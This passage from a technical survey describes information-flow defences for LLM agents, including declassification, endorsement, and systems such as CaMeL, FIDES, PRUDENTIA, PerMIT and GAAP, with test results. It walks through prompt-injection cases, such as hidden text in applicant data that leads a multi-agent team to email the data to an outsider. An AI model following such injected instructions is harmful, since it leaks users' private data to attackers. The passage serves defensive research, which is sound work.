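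Isolation can fail between agents even if each agent is secure by itself. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first agent fetched the applicants' data, which contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent never showed this text to its planner, but it put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, and its planner added an email to the outsider.

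Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that each agent's planner reads only the instructions. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent individually, and none with separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

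## Declassification, endorsement and other controlled exceptions

Isolation doesn't help when restricted data has to reach a new reader, or when the agent must act on what an untrusted document says. An organisation can then relax a label under a stated rule. Declassification lowers a confidentiality label so that more people may read the data. Endorsement lets a system treat untrusted data as trusted. Both deliberately break noninterference, so the remaining protection depends on how tightly the rule limits the exception.

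### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort rules for releasing secrets by the question each one answers:

| Question | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| What may the system release? | The average of a list of salaries, but no individual salary |
| Who may release it? | Only the owner of the data |
| Where may the release happen? | Secret data may become public only by passing through a designated declassifier |
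| When may it happen? | A customer gets a software key only after paying |

A rule that addresses only one of these questions is often easy to abuse. In one of their examples, a shop may log up to four digits of a customer's credit card number for each purchase. The rule limits what the shop releases but not who chooses the digits. An attacker can request different digits each time and collect the full 16-digit number after four purchases.

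The salary rule has a similar weakness. Suppose ten employees earn an average of 50,000, and the average rises to 51,000 when an eleventh joins. If nobody else's pay has changed, anyone who sees both averages can work out that the newcomer earns 11 × 51,000 − 10 × 50,000 = 61,000.

### Owners who can relax only their own restrictions

In earlier systems, declassification required a program or official with authority over everyone's data. That doesn't suit organisations that don't trust one another. The decentralized label model, which Myers and Liskov (1997) introduced in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, records who imposed each restriction. A label lists the owners of the data and the readers each owner permits:

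```
{hospital: Ana, Ben;  insurer: Ben, Cara}
```

Only Ben may read this data, because only he is on both the hospital's list and the insurer's. The hospital can let Cara read it too by adding her to its own list, but it cannot add Ana to the insurer's list. If the label recorded only the final result, {Ben}, the system could not determine whose permission Ana or Cara lacked.

Myers and Liskov show how this works in a medical study. The researchers use a statistics package whose makers want to protect a private database of their own:

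| Stage | Whose restrictions apply | Who may read the data |
|---|---|---|
| A patient has a medical history | Patient | Patient, hospital |
| A trusted program removes identifying details, acting for the patient | Researchers | Patient, researchers |
| The researchers prepare the data for the package | Researchers | Researchers, makers |
| The package combines the data with the private database | Researchers, makers | Makers |
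| The makers lift their restriction on the result | Researchers | Researchers, makers |
| The researchers publish the result | None | Everyone |

After the fourth stage, the researchers cannot read the results of their own study. The makers can fix this without releasing the rest of their database or removing any restriction the researchers imposed.

The model guarantees that no owner can weaken another's restriction, but an owner can still make an unwise decision. For example, publishing the result is safe only if the study includes enough patients that nobody can extract information about any one of them. An attacker might also trick a program that acts with an owner's authority.

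### Keeping attackers out of the decision

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate this danger with a short program, in which z is secret and y is public:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Declassification is robust if attackers can't control whether a program releases a secret or which secret it releases. An attacker could gain that control by changing the condition for release or by copying a different secret into the variable being released. When declassification is robust, attackers who interfere with the program learn no more than those who only watch it, so a reviewer can check what the program releases in normal operation without imagining every possible attack.

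Robustness does not limit how much a program releases. A program that publishes a whole salary list satisfies it if no attacker influenced the decision to publish. Robustness is also too strict for some ordinary programs. In a password check, an untrusted person supplies the guess and so influences what the program reveals about the password. Myers and colleagues therefore let programs endorse particular untrusted values, which gives attackers limited influence over what the program releases. They call this weaker guarantee qualified robustness.

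Kolluri and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. Their policy lets a tool send data out only if the recipients are permitted readers or the decision to send it was made in a trusted context. Sending data to anyone who is not a permitted reader counts as a declassification. If a user tells an agent to send a confidential quote to a new supplier, the agent can send the email. But if the agent has read an untrusted web page first, the system has to ask the user, because the page might have influenced the decision.

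A trusted context protects against attackers but not against the model's own mistakes. If the model misunderstands the user and emails a salary list to the whole company, the rule allows the email. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow checks can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, not against the model's errors.

### Endorsing a document once

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES, which hides untrusted data in variables. To avoid needless blocks, PRUDENTIA makes three changes:

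1. The agent can see the label on its own context, and each tool's description states the policy for that tool.
2. Before opening a hidden variable, the agent is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards.
3. When the agent opens a variable, it can ask the user to endorse the contents. If the user agrees, the contents count as trusted, and so does the agent's context.

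The same policy checks still run on every tool call, so bad planning can cause extra requests or failed tasks but cannot bypass the policy.

Suppose a user asks the agent to complete a ten-item to-do list in an email, and each item requires a consequential action. The email is harmless, but it is labeled untrusted. If the agent reads it without endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can complete the list after a single request.

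Endorsement is unnecessary when no consequential action will follow. In one test run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. The agent opened the calendar entries and an email without asking for endorsement, and answered with no interventions. But the link came from an untrusted email, so the user still had to judge whether it was genuine.

PRUDENTIA does not offer declassification in the same way. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve each transfer separately.

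### Measuring how often people must step in

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of an agent's autonomy. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of interventions needed across all the tasks the agent completes. The other measure is the task completion rate with at most k interventions per task:

```
TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k interventions / all tasks
```

With endorsement, the to-do list counts as completed from k = 1. Without it, the list counts only from k = 10.

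They use these measures to object to earlier studies, which compared agents under different approval conditions. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, a basic agent without information-flow control completed 62.5% of tasks with unlimited approvals, while FIDES completed 50.1% with none. Comparing these figures makes FIDES look about 12 percentage points worse. But the basic agent needs approval for every consequential action, and without approvals it completed only 24.3% of tasks.

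This correction is fair for a company that would otherwise require approval for every such action. It is less relevant to someone who already runs an agent with the permission checks switched off. That person gets the basic agent's full completion rate with no interruptions and no protection, so switching to FIDES would still mean fewer completed tasks.

PRUDENTIA improved on FIDES with three of the four models:

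| Model | Basic agent, TCR@0 | FIDES, TCR@0 | PRUDENTIA, TCR@0 | FIDES, interventions | PRUDENTIA, interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

With o4-mini, interventions fell by a factor of 1.9. Completion with unlimited approvals fell from 75.7% to 73.2%, well within the variation between runs. The gain was largest with GPT-5 and negative with GPT-4o, the only model of the four that does not reason before answering. Planning around policies seems to require a capable planner. It also costs more, with PRUDENTIA costing roughly twice as much per task as FIDES on GPT-4o.

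The number of interventions alone can mislead because it leaves out failed tasks. FIDES needed only 7.8 interventions with GPT-4o, but even with unlimited approvals it completed 56.3% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent.

### One decision that carries the risk

No people took part in these tests, so Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve every harmless request and stop every action caused by an attack. Anthropic's testers, however, caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking for approval less often might keep people more attentive, but an endorsement also makes each mistake more harmful.

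Suppose the email contains three malicious items, and the user has a 17% chance of noticing a problem each time the agent asks. If the user judges each action independently, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, and a user who caught one would probably look harder at the rest. With a single endorsement the chance is 17%, and if the user misses the problem, all three actions go ahead without another prompt. Real users might do better or worse with a document than with separate commands, because an instruction can hide in a long email but a strange item may also stand out in a list of ten.

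*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) requires endorsement of exact values instead of whole documents. It protects an agent's memory by hiding untrusted entries from the planner. Before a sensitive tool can use a hidden value, a gate displays the value, its source and the user's original instruction for confirmation by a person, a language model or both. Computer-checked proofs show that untrusted memory can reach a sensitive action only through such a confirmation. Any attack the system is designed to resist therefore needs a mistaken confirmation, which an auditor can find in the log. The proofs do not show that a confirmation is correct, but no attack succeeded in tests where models made the decision.

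An attacker might also try to make the agent request or perform an endorsement. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a language, LLMbda, in which this fails because the result stays untrusted if untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement. Endorsing a value also leaves its confidentiality unchanged, so a secret password remains secret.

### Endorsement without a person

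Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, replace the approver with a fixed check. Their agent, SA-CUA, operates a computer through its screen and hides untrusted parts of the screen from the planner. Suppose a user asks it to install a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. The agent endorses the name in three steps:

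1. An isolated model extracts the name from the post.
2. A component that has not seen the name works out what to expect from trusted sources, such as the user's request, an approved website or the planner's own knowledge.
3. Ordinary code compares the two. If they match, the name becomes trusted.

Asking another model whether the name looks right would be less safe, because the text could contain an argument for its own acceptance. An attacker can make the check against trusted sources fail, but cannot get a value of their choosing through it as long as those sources are sound. As a practical compromise, Seip and colleagues used GitHub as a reference even though its users can write there.

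In tests with the model Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of 65 tasks in which a malicious instruction was presented as a necessary step. An unprotected agent completed 95.4%, and a version of CaMeL adapted to computer use completed 18.5%. Attacks succeeded on 46.2% of the tasks against the unprotected agent and on none against the other two.

The check was much more restrictive in ordinary use. On two sets of tasks without attacks, SA-CUA completed 30.6% and 50.5%, while the unprotected agent completed 58.3% and 90.9%. Many of these tasks depended on information that no trusted source could confirm, such as a seller's description of a used laptop. SA-CUA also cannot endorse anything if the user only says "follow the instructions on screen", because it has nothing to compare the instructions with. A classifier sends such requests back for more detail, so the user still has some work to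 do at the start of the task.

### Single-use and standing permission

An exception can cover one action or continue indefinitely. APPA's permission covers a single call. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) limits exceptions by destination. Trusted code checks a value, such as a file path, and releases it for one particular field. *Trident* (2026) describes an agent that may pay an amount taken from an untrusted invoice, up to a cap. The amount stays untrusted, and the account balance after the payment is also untrusted, so the agent cannot obtain a trusted copy of the amount by reading the balance.

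Standing permissions reduce interruptions further. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system that stores the user's decisions about which recipients may receive which data. If a user lets an airline receive their passport number, GAAP does not ask again the next time they check in. The user can instead choose "just once", or withdraw a permission later. GAAP also records what it has sent, so the airline's confirmation can carry the same label as the passport number when the agent tries to forward that confirmation to a friend.

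Across 100 tasks, storing permissions reduced requests from an average of 3.8 to 1.5 per task. One task needed 57 requests without stored permissions and 7 with them. But 80 of the tasks were variations on the other 20, which favours a system that reuses earlier answers. People whose work varies more would probably see a smaller reduction.

The longer a permission lasts, the more likely it is to cover something the user did not have in mind:

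| Permission | What it covers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve one action | That action | The user has to answer so often that they stop reading |
| Endorse a document in PRUDENTIA | Everything the agent does because of the document during the task | A hidden instruction becomes trusted too |
| Confirm a value in PerMIT | Every later use of that value with the same tool | The agent uses the right value for the wrong purpose |
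| Store a data item and recipient in GAAP | Every later transfer of that item to that recipient | The contents or the circumstances change |

In PerMIT, a bank account that the user confirmed for a refund could receive an unrelated payment months later, because the confirmation is not tied to a task, a date or an amount. GAAP identifies a file by its location, so if a user lets a colleague have a file of customer reviews and later adds salaries to it by hand, the old permission also covers the salaries.

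Once enough users have endorsed a shared memory for a tool, PerMIT can also let everyone else use it with that tool without checking. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the risk of accepting a malicious entry falls as the community grows. The result depends on how accurately people or models check the entries. If most of them approve by reflex, a large number of endorsements is weak evidence that an entry is safe.

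Routine exceptions also weaken a guarantee without making any check fail. Sabelfeld and Sands propose that adding a declassification should never make a secure program insecure. Under this principle, a system with a hundred exceptions can still satisfy its formal definition of security, although the definition now rules out much less. Landwehr's warning about routine downgrading also applies, since a dangerous request is harder to notice among hundreds of ordinary ones.

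If users grant the same exception almost every time, the original label may be wrong. A company whose staff endorse every timetable from the facilities office could label that office's emails as trusted, if it had a reliable way to verify the sender. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that authentication establishes where a message came from, not whether it is safe to follow.
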